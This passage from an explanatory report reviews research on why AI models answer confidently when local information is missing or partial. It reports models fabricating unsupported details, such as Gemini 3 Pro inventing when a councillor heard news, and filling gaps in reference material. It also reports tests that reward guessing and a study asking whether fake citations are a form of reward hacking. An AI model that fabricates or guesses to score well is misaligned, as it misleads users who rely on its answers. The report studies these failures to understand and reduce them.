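The check has a worse problem with local information. If the model has no confident answer from memory, there is nothing to compare with the page's answer, so it goes through. On HotpotQA, Phi-4-mini had no answer from memory to 95% of the questions, and the check lowered its misleading figure only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model is unlikely to remember when one small library closes, so the check would rarely catch a directory that lists the wrong time.

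### Pages that name only the category

A page can also be accurate but too broad. The drug lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fat, but a page about the drug may mention only hyperlipidemia, the general condition. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied what models do with such a page. The title stands for "Category-Level Answering from Deficient Evidence," their name for guessing a specific answer when the page names only its category.

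The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions from a database of drugs and diseases. The model read extracts about the drug from Wikipedia and medical abstracts, then chose one of five diseases or "Not enough information to tell." Some extracts named the right disease, some named only its category, and some mentioned neither. For the main analysis, the researchers kept the 481 questions whose wrong options were all closely related to the right answer, so that the category alone would not reveal it.

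| Model | Declined, silent page | Declined, category page | Wrong, silent page | Wrong, category page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 18.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 24.4% | 44.7% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect, because the silent and category pages were paired with different questions. To correct for that, Rayeed and colleagues also asked every question without a page and measured the change when the page was added. A silent page raised the share of declined questions by 28.5 percentage points, and a category page raised it by 14.7. The difference of 13.8 points is their main result.

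Models still abstained more often with a category page than with no page, but the increase was only half of what a silent page produced. The adjustment also removed nearly all of the gap for Qwen2.5 7B, leaving 1.1 points.

A second experiment is cleaner because it holds the question fixed. The researchers took 130 questions whose pages named the right disease. In one version of the pages they replaced the name with the disease's category, and in another they deleted the sentence. Models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often when the page gave the category than when the sentence was deleted, and they answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. The remaining 12 points or so must be additional right answers, perhaps because the models had already learned many of these well-documented facts.

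Memory helped less when Rayeed and colleagues repeated the main test with species, asking for example what a particular animal eats. Abstention fell by about the same amount, 14.3 points. But only 22% to 28% of the answers models gave from category pages were right, compared with 20% for picking one of the five species at random. The species test is probably the better guide to local questions.

Explicitly telling the models to decline when a page named only a broad category made them decline more often on all three kinds of page. The rate rose by 15.2 percentage points on category pages, 14.0 points on pages that gave no information about the answer, and 9.1 points on pages that contained the answer.

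The multiple-choice format affects these results because it gives the model specific diseases to choose from. In a check on 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a category page, and between 17.5% and 45.0% of the replies gave the category instead. So in an ordinary chat, a broad page may lead to a vague answer more often than to an invented one.

Models also abstained more often with the pages that lacked the answer than with no text, which complicates the Gemma finding. Insufficient text therefore can't always be worse than none. It seems to do harm when it contains something that could pass for an answer or that helps the model arrive at one.

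### Questions that the pages cover only in part

People often ask several things at once, and the retrieved pages may answer only some of them. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the university requires, and whether a 70% average is enough, but the pages might cover only the first two.

For *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote five three-part questions about British immigration, university admission and a software tool. Each question came with six versions of the reference material: three covered one part each, two covered a pair of parts, and one covered all three. Mohammadi gave each of the 30 resulting cases five times to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and five times to Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model then marked every part of every answer.

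Some of the material could mislead. In one case it explained that a visa holder must pay the health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to care, but not what the payment covers. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

The basic prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and supplied the material. With this prompt, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one instruction, to answer only from the material and to point out any part that it didn't cover. The rate fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Claude withheld none.

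A claim counts as unsupported even if it is true, so 71% is not an error rate. Claude may have remembered some of the visa rules correctly, but it would be less likely to remember the rules for one town's parking permits.

After the instruction, most of the remaining errors were subtler. The models dropped the source's hedges, which made the material sound stronger than it was. "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the score needed is 6.5, and material about how many job sites prohibit bots became a simple "no." A reader can discover these errors only by opening the source and comparing the wording.

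The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on the judge. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 found such claims in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found them in 17% and 19% of the same parts. The main result depends less on the judge. With Sonnet judging, Claude Haiku's unsupported claims about uncovered parts still fell from 85% to 2%. But this is a pilot, with 30 cases from one author.

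### Why did the same kind of instruction fail elsewhere?

Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, then gave them 300 questions with insufficient evidence. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of them, whereas Setiawan's models answered at most 1% when evidence was missing.

The likely reason is how the researchers removed the evidence. Setiawan took away every passage that contained the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao often left most of the evidence in place. One of their examples asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The passage that names Bong Joon-ho as the director stays, and the one with his birth year goes. The model has done half the work and needs only a year, which it may well remember. (The 40.0% to 99.3% includes any right answers of this kind.)

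They also measured how easy some tests are. Counting the words that a question shares with a passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993, where 0.5 is chance. The score drops to 0.573 when people write the unanswerable questions specifically about the passage. A model that abstains when the text is obviously about something else may therefore still fail when the text is on topic but lacks the answer. The format may also matter, because Setiawan required an explicit decision before each answer.

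Real searches return many passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. Chen, Hua and Xiao point out that this kind of search always returns its highest-ranked passages, even if the answer isn't in the index. A question about a small town will therefore rarely return nothing.

### An invented example: bin day in Harrow Creek

Harrow Creek is a fictional town in the fictional Dunmore County, and another state has a town of the same name. A resident asks an AI assistant which day the bins go out, but no page the assistant can find gives the answer.

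| What the search returns | Closest experimental condition | What models did in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| A history of the town and some recycling tips, with no collection days | Setiawan's missing evidence, or a silent page in *CLADE* | Answered at most 1% of the time when told to abstain |
| A county page: "Collection is on Tuesday or Thursday, depending on the town" | A category page in *CLADE* | Declined less often than with a silent page, by 13.8 points |
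| A page from the other Harrow Creek: "Bins go out on Wednesday" | Setiawan's misleading evidence | Answered 13.6% to 74.3% of the time despite the instruction |

Given the county page, the best reply is a specific hedge, saying that collection is on Tuesday or Thursday but that the assistant couldn't find which day applies to Harrow Creek. The assistant may guess instead, since a guess would be right about half the time. Rayeed and colleagues found that abstention dropped most for categories with at most 20 members, and here the category has two. If the page gave Tuesday for the whole county, it would be sufficient context and the assistant should answer Tuesday.

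Suppose the resident also asks whether the bins take glass, and the county page has a rule on glass for every town. This case now matches Mohammadi's. A good assistant would give the rule and admit that it doesn't know the day.

The namesake case matches the experiments least closely. Setiawan's altered passages were false, and nothing in the other passages contradicted them. The page from the other Harrow Creek is true, and it may contain a clue such as the name of the state. With that clue, the text is insufficient in the same way as a page about the wrong Paris, and a model could detect this. But the system may have split the page into passages and kept only the one about Wednesday, which may lack the clue. None of these experiments tested namesakes, so the last row of the table is an analogy rather than a forecast.

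### How far do results on small models carry over?

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Google's AI answers, and Setiawan warns that the largest models remain untested on GRAB-RAG. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least within the range tested. In Chen, Hua and Xiao's test, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered 55.3% of the questions that lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 40.7% for the 14-billion model and 48.7% for the 32-billion model. On category pages in *CLADE*, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate when it answered than the one with 7 billion.

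At least one recent commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also tends to fill gaps, and the same fix works on it. One sentence in the prompt cut its rate of gap-filling from 71% to zero. This sensitivity to the prompt makes it hard to predict what a product will do, because users generally can't see the instructions it gives its model.

On misleading pages, the small models' results are probably a better guide to local questions than to general ones. A large model has an advantage when a passage names Jaime Jarrín as president of India, because it learned the president's name in training, but it has no such advantage when the passage is about Harrow Creek's bins. Setiawan's models could answer only 12.0% of the altered questions correctly from memory, so they were in roughly the same position as a much larger model answering questions about a small town. Setiawan also cites a 2024 study by Jian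 Xie and colleagues, in which the leading models of the time readily accepted coherent false passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. This is still an argument by analogy, and a test of current models on false local pages would be better evidence.

The biggest difference between these experiments and a product may be that the model in all of them got one fixed set of passages and couldn't ask for more. A product can search again, open the full page, and see from the address that it belongs to a different state. That could be enough to prevent the error with the namesake's page. With the county page, these steps would help only if Harrow Creek had published its collection day somewhere the search could reach.

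## Why does missing information lead to a confident answer?

A model that lacks a fact could write "I don't know," but it often writes an answer instead. Researchers have four main explanations: models learn rare facts poorly, the usual tests reward guessing, a familiar name can switch off the tendency to decline, and the later stages of training make models overconfident. More than one can be true, because they concern different stages of building and running a model. The explanation about tests is probably the best known, but it has the least direct evidence.

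### Facts that few pages mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training data. A program counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

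The counts overstate how many documents state the fact. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten may include only three or four that state the fact. Even fewer might state a small library's Saturday hours.

People given the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few because the model had already done poorly on them. This is good evidence that the number of documents affects accuracy and isn't just correlated with it.

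Collecting more text may not help much. In a comparison of five large training datasets, facts that were rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Retrieval helped more, provided the search found a relevant document.

All this explains why a model hasn't learned when the library closes, but not why it gives a time anyway, since Kandpal and colleagues measured only whether answers were right.

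### The argument from facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links a lack of knowledge to fabrication. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The first half of the argument is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the post-training that turns them into assistants.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's way of estimating the chance that the next item sampled will be new. His estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear only once. If that share is a fifth in a large sample, the sample probably missed many other items. For a model, a new item is a question whose answer never appeared in training, so the share of facts that appear only once in training indicates how often the model will have to guess.

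Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the number of questions the training data answers exactly once, divided by *N*. *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the base model is.

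Kalai and colleagues give a simplified example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should get at least 20% wrong. The full bound includes other terms that lower this minimum. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is 18% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with a million. With ten thousand, it falls below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. A town with a few thousand facts is far too small for the bound to apply to it alone, but the bound could apply to a whole category, such as the opening hours of every business in a country.

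The proof also assumes that answers follow no pattern. Phone numbers nearly fit this assumption, but library hours do not, because most libraries close at similar times and a model can make a decent guess. The proof further assumes that the training data contains no errors and that questions come up as often in use as they do in training. These two assumptions probably make the bound too low for local questions. For example, residents ask about their library much more often than web pages mention it.

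Calibration has a narrower meaning here than it does for a finished assistant. The term *δ* compares the probability the model gives to certain texts with how often such texts occur in the training data. A calibrated base model therefore writes "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training data. The phrase is rare in text about local facts, because someone who doesn't know when a library closes usually doesn't publish a page about it.

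A base model whose training data doesn't include a person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, which would be perfectly calibrated. But it still has to write one date, and the sentence sounds equally confident whether that date had a probability of 99% or 0.3%.

In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) mention town meeting notes as a likely source of one-off facts. They also point out an exception to their account. Books and articles usually appear in many places online, so few references should be one-offs, yet models have often invented them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. A model could likewise get a local fact wrong even if several websites repeat it.

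### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it has no relevant information. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because the tests they use to compare models give no credit for that answer.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right about the bin day in Harrow Creek. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average, however small the chance of being right. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because the same scoring applies when the search finds nothing.

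Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a wrong answer costing *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) The guess about the bins now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is better. For a chance *p* of being right, the average score from answering is

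*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 3, the assistant that answered all hundred questions about one town would score −140, and the one that declined half of them would score 2.

Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine mark answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented facts could get 5 or 6.

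Kalai and colleagues give a real example of the problem from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest, but it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy.

GPT-5-mini could also guess when told to. When the prompt said that only right answers counted, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong ones by 55.9, or nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

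The same paper tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice, compared the two answers, and declined if they disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from the rounded published scores.

| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
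| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but a user who wanted to know whether a library was open would probably prefer it.

These results show that the tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused the models to guess, because none of the experiments trained a model under two different marking schemes.

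Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, investigated the cause by testing twelve open models, some base and the rest at later stages of training, with 900 questions about court cases and scientific and medical publications. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. This increase is hard to explain by ignorance alone, since a base model should, if anything, know less about what counts as a good citation than a post-trained one.

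But Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed: post-training did not increase fabrication most where it was most tempting. Some questions asked for real works that few people had cited, and others for works that did not exist. A model is unlikely to produce a correct reference in either case, but the best response differs. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected effect, though a repeat with fifteen models and an 83% chance also did not detect it.

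The wording of the prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in post-trained models and less common in the three original base models. This could simply be because models trained to follow instructions supply sources when asked. The restaurant audit's prompt, which asked for ten names and nothing else, may have had a similar effect. Naboulsi concludes that reward is a possible but unproven cause, which seems right.

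*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a language model cannot be rewarded for guessing instead of withholding an answer, because it always has to compute a next word and has no mechanism for withholding one. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of its 2025 paper, takes the opposite position, that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

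OpenAI's argument is stronger. "I don't know" is also a sequence of next words, and a change in the prompt alone made GPT-5-mini almost stop using it. The objection is more plausible in a weaker form, that a model may be able to write "I don't know" without any reliable internal signal of when it applies.

### When a familiar name switches off caution

Models seem to have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name, which is different from whether they have learned the fact being asked about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. Some of these patterns depended on whether the model recognized the person or thing in the question.

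The researchers then altered the patterns directly. They could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it didn't know when it would otherwise have declined. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed only the model's internal activity and its behavior changed as a result. They had found the patterns in a base model, but these also affected refusals in its chat version. Chat training apparently used an existing recognition mechanism.

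Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for similar mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model from "features," which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how the features influence each other. They then tested their conclusions by changing features in the real model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento."

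According to a reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model declines by default to answer questions about a name unless it is familiar. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer.

The mechanism fails when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model doesn't know the answer to the user's question about it. The review's example is Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes such cases as "misfires" that can cause hallucinations.

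It's unclear how common these misfires are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. They also studied only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced.

If the mechanism is general, a local name that the model only partly knows could plausibly trigger it. This is an inference, since the examples above are famous people, not local businesses. A model might have seen a restaurant's name in dozens of reviews without ever seeing its lunch prices. Many local names are also made of familiar parts. There are St. Mary's churches and Main Street diners all over the United States, so a model could recognize the name without knowing anything about the one in question.

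The legal answers about Sydney, a famous name, offer weak support. Curran and colleagues found more errors there but hardly more "No Law" replies, and those replies are a poor measure of caution.

### How later training affects confidence

Developers commonly turn a base model into an assistant with preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and the developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. If people prefer answers that sound confident, or can't tell which confident answers are wrong, this training could teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it knows.

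The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so. Several other studies from that period found the same thing, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026).

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to measure how post-training changed open models from 2024. Base models made high-confidence errors on only 0.2% to 0.5% of questions. Post-training raised calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

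The base models assigned low probabilities to their answers about unfamiliar names, while the post-trained models assigned probabilities of at least 95% to invented answers. If the same is true for local names, post-training removes a warning that a product could have used to decide when to search again or decline to answer.

Preference training may not be the whole cause, because this comparison covers all the stages of post-training together. The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

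Reinforcement learning can also increase overconfidence without using human preferences. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found this on mathematics problems when models were rewarded for answers a program could verify. If that reward gives no credit for "I don't know," it works like right-or-wrong marking, except that it affects the model during training rather than a developer's choice between finished models. The models in that study were already badly calibrated before the extra training, with calibration errors above 0.3, so good calibration isn't guaranteed even before this step.

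Further training does not always make calibration worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested different kinds of further training on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already been through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning slightly lowered its calibration error, to 0.135. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, restored good calibration.

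Outsiders usually can't compare a commercial model with its base version, because companies don't release the base versions. They can still test the finished model for overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the marking rule along with each SimpleQA question. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the consistency check. They would have done better by declining every question. Leading models were therefore still overconfident at the end of 2025, though this experiment doesn't show why.

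### Which explanation predicts caution?

The four explanations lead to different expectations about what a model will do as local information thins, at least when it answers from memory.

| Explanation | What should happen as information thins |
|---|---|
| Models learn rare facts badly | More wrong answers, and more invention unless later training teaches the model to decline |
| Tests reward guessing | The model keeps answering, however low its chance of being right |
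| A familiar name suppresses refusal | Invention about half-known names, then caution once the name is wholly unfamiliar |
| Later training weakens calibration | Confidence stays high while accuracy falls |

Only the explanation about familiar names predicts that a model will become more cautious without a change in its instructions or training. It also predicts that the model will do worst on subjects with enough of an online record for it to recognize the name but too little for it to answer correctly.

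An experiment could test whether a familiar name makes a model less likely to decline, or whether only the rarity of the fact matters. Researchers would choose restaurants whose lunch prices nobody has published, some with hundreds of reviews and some with only a few, and add some that don't exist. They would ask a model for the prices, giving it no search tool and telling it that it may decline. If only rarity matters, the model should invent prices about equally often for all three groups, because the price is missing every time. If a familiar name makes declining less likely, the model should invent prices most often for the much-reviewed restaurants and least often for the nonexistent ones.

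The restaurant audit can't settle this because its prompts called for names rather than facts about a name in the question. Repeating the new experiment with a stated penalty for errors would show how much of the guessing is a default that the model can drop. To find out whether later training had removed a warning, the researchers would need to compare the probabilities that an open model and its published base version give to the same invented price.

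## How do search assistants report on places with little news coverage?

Search assistants usually answer even when a place has little news coverage. Google's AI summaries are shorter and less specific for American counties with little local news, but Google still shows them. Chatbots that can't find the right article often answer from a different one. In an early 2025 test of eight search tools, only one declined more often than it answered.

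### Counties without a newspaper

The most direct evidence is Aubin Le Quéré's (2026) audit of AI Overviews, Google's AI summaries, across all of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States. In a talk on the audit, *Auditing Google’s AI Overviews for Local Information Seeking*, she reported that Google generated summaries at very high rates even where little information was available. For counties with fewer resources, the summaries drew disproportionately on databases and aggregators (sites that gather material from elsewhere) rather than on local news or government pages.

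*AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article about an earlier preview of the work, adds that queries about news deserts, such as a request for a county's crime statistics, returned shorter and less specific summaries. Neither account gives figures, so it is unclear whether the shorter summaries were missing one clause or most of their content.

It is also hard to know what counts as a very high rate of AI summaries, because the rate depends on how people phrase their queries. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A 60% rate for county queries would therefore be unusually high if people typed keywords, but not if they asked questions.

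The first way Google can abstain is by showing no summary, and it seems to do this for some subjects. Xu and colleagues found that summaries appeared markedly less often for politically sensitive topics. Google apparently doesn't withhold summaries in the same way when information is scarce.

Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than the other results on the first page, whereas Aubin Le Quéré worries about low-quality sources. Both could be right, because there are many good pages about trending subjects but not about a county without reporters.

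A database may be the best source for crime statistics, and CJR notes that the data in these summaries might be accurate. But a database probably won't show whether a rise in assaults came from one bad weekend or from a change in how the police record them, which a local reporter could have found out.

### Is a short answer a hedge?

A shorter summary has the advantage of making fewer claims that could be false. If Google's model leaves out whatever its sources don't support, it behaves better than the models that filled gaps in Mohammadi's experiment.

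A short answer is not a hedge, because it doesn't tell the user what is missing. Suppose someone asks about crime in the fictional Dunmore County, which has no newspaper, and gets one sentence: "The violent crime rate is below the state average." The answer for a neighboring county with a newspaper is a full paragraph about burglaries, a new police chief and a dispute over patrols. Someone who saw both answers might wonder why the first was so short, but the person who asked about Dunmore sees only that one and could easily conclude that not much happens there.

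So an answer's length could be a signal only to a user who knew how long the answer would normally be. Even that user could not tell from the length whether little had happened in the county or events there had gone unreported.

Users don't seem to make up for this by being more suspicious. In an experiment Aubin Le Quéré ran with online workers, participants rated AI Overviews as significantly higher in quality and more credible than traditional search results, whatever the sources behind them. This result is about sources rather than length, but it suggests that people don't discount a summary because its evidence is weak.

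People may only skim citations. CJR describes interviews with twenty people who use AI for news, some of whom scanned the citations for names such as CNN and often didn't click. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on the first page of ordinary results, so checking those results below the summary wouldn't always help.

*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) includes an example that helps distinguish a short answer from a hedge. Three assistants were supposed to provide a supplementary estimate, but all three referred to the main findings without giving it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported that it could not open the PDF. Gemini 3 gave a partial answer without the estimate. Both answers were incomplete, but only Claude's told the user what had gone wrong and where to look. The paper also describes cases where unsupported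 answers replaced missing information, "making exclusion appear as completeness."

Google could change the display as well as the wording. ADM+S, an Australian research center, describes a study that suggests showing how many sources support each citation and ranking them by authority. This would help a little, though five aggregators that copied the same database would count as five sources. For Dunmore, a sentence such as "I found crime figures but no local reporting" would be more useful.

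### Six chatbots and the day's BBC stories

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how chatbots handle questions that require searching for very recent facts. Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected the top stories from six regional services of BBC News. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested, turned each service's daily stories into 25 multiple-choice questions in that service's language, each with five options. Six chatbots with web search then answered all 2,100 questions.

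| Chatbot | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

These scores are impressive for events the BBC had reported only hours earlier. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, while the averages for Arabic, Russian, Turkish and the French-language African service were between 88.9% and 90.0%. The use of a language other than English therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker Hindi results.

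Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large press, so Hindi news is not local in the narrow sense. But the chatbots' search tools seem to index and rank only a small part of it well. Suzgun and colleagues blame the search rather than the models' grasp of Hindi, because the chatbots wrote the language fluently.

The effect of turning search off supports this. Without search, GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 31 percentage points on the US and Canada questions but by only 15 on the Hindi questions, so search was adding about half as much for Hindi.

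Some of the Hindi gap does come from local news, however. BBC Hindi had more stories about local affairs, transport and education than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on these subjects in every region. Hindi accuracy was still lower when the researchers compared only education stories, so the choice of stories doesn't explain the whole gap.

The BBC is also a favorable case because other outlets often publish the same facts. Claude got 90.4% of the questions right without ever citing the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers (the programs that collect web pages). When only one small paper covers a county board meeting, an assistant has no other outlet to draw on.

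### What the chatbots did when the search failed

Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers from all six services, not just Hindi, by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the same subject with different details and answered from that. Together these make up 71.5% of the errors. All three models assigned the same cause to only 54.5% of the errors, so the split between causes is approximate.

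Failed searches were most common for what the paper calls "hyper-local details." In Hindi, these included incidents in villages, decisions by local officials, and remarks by people the English-language press had hardly covered.

One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but GPT-5's written reasoning shows that it found a shipping site that gave 10% and chose that figure. GPT-5 repeated a source rather than fabricating a number, and the source may have been right about a slightly different figure. Suzgun and colleagues score answers against the BBC's wording, so some of the "errors" they count are disagreements between two reasonable sources.

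A less defensible answer concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. A councillor described waiting for news of his wife and learning after 5 p.m. that she was safe. Gemini 3 Pro didn't find this detail. It found that the lockdown began at 1:20 p.m. and lasted "more than two hours," inferred that people left at around 3:30 p.m., and gave that as the time when the councillor learned the news. None of the sources it found gave the time he heard, so the model made one up from facts about the lockdown.

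GPT-5 sometimes chose an answer that didn't match even the substitute source it had found. A multiple-choice question in Arabic asked how many residents the authorities had evacuated from Ksar el-Kebir, a flooded Moroccan city. The BBC reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, which wasn't among the options, and chose 10,000. It should have treated the missing option as a sign that it had found the wrong report or an old one.

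The multiple-choice format pushed the chatbots toward answers like these because none of the five options was "I don't know." They could still have flagged the problem in their reasoning. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, a chatbot that couldn't find the Hindi article answered from an English one with "no or limited indication that the source has shifted."

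The researchers also argue that the chatbots rely on English sources for Hindi news, based partly on the finding that English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions. But it accounted for only 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, a Hindi news site. The questions also came from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get. The individual wrong answers are better evidence for the argument than the citation ranking.

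### When "I could not find it" counts as an error

On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues also asked the questions without the five answer options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy dropped from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on which of three AI models graded them. The drop ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22 for GPT-4o mini. Since people rarely give a chatbot five options, the lower figures are probably closer to the accuracy users get.

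The chatbots failed about 29% of open questions, but that figure doesn't show how often users get a false answer. The marking rules counted replies such as "I could not find..." as incorrect, so the failures mix invented details with honest abstentions, as in the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Suzgun and colleagues have released their data and outputs, so somebody could count the abstentions.

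Consumer chatbots may also hedge more than the tested versions did. The researchers sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces, which lack the instructions that consumer apps add. Anthropic's published instructions for the Claude app, for example, tell the model to say when it isn't certain of what it remembers. The researchers don't claim to know how much such instructions matter.

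### Questions that start from a mistake

People also get details wrong when they ask about the news. To test how chatbots handle such mistakes, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian stories and gave the questions to four of the chatbots. They added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer," that let the chatbot reject the question. This is the only part of the study in which a chatbot could formally decline.

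| Chatbot | Right final answer | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. GPT-5's 19% is barely better than guessing among six options.

Detecting a false premise and answering well were fairly separate skills. Claude detected most of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway. Its warning would help only someone who read the full reasoning. Grok detected fewer, but its search still often found the right facts.

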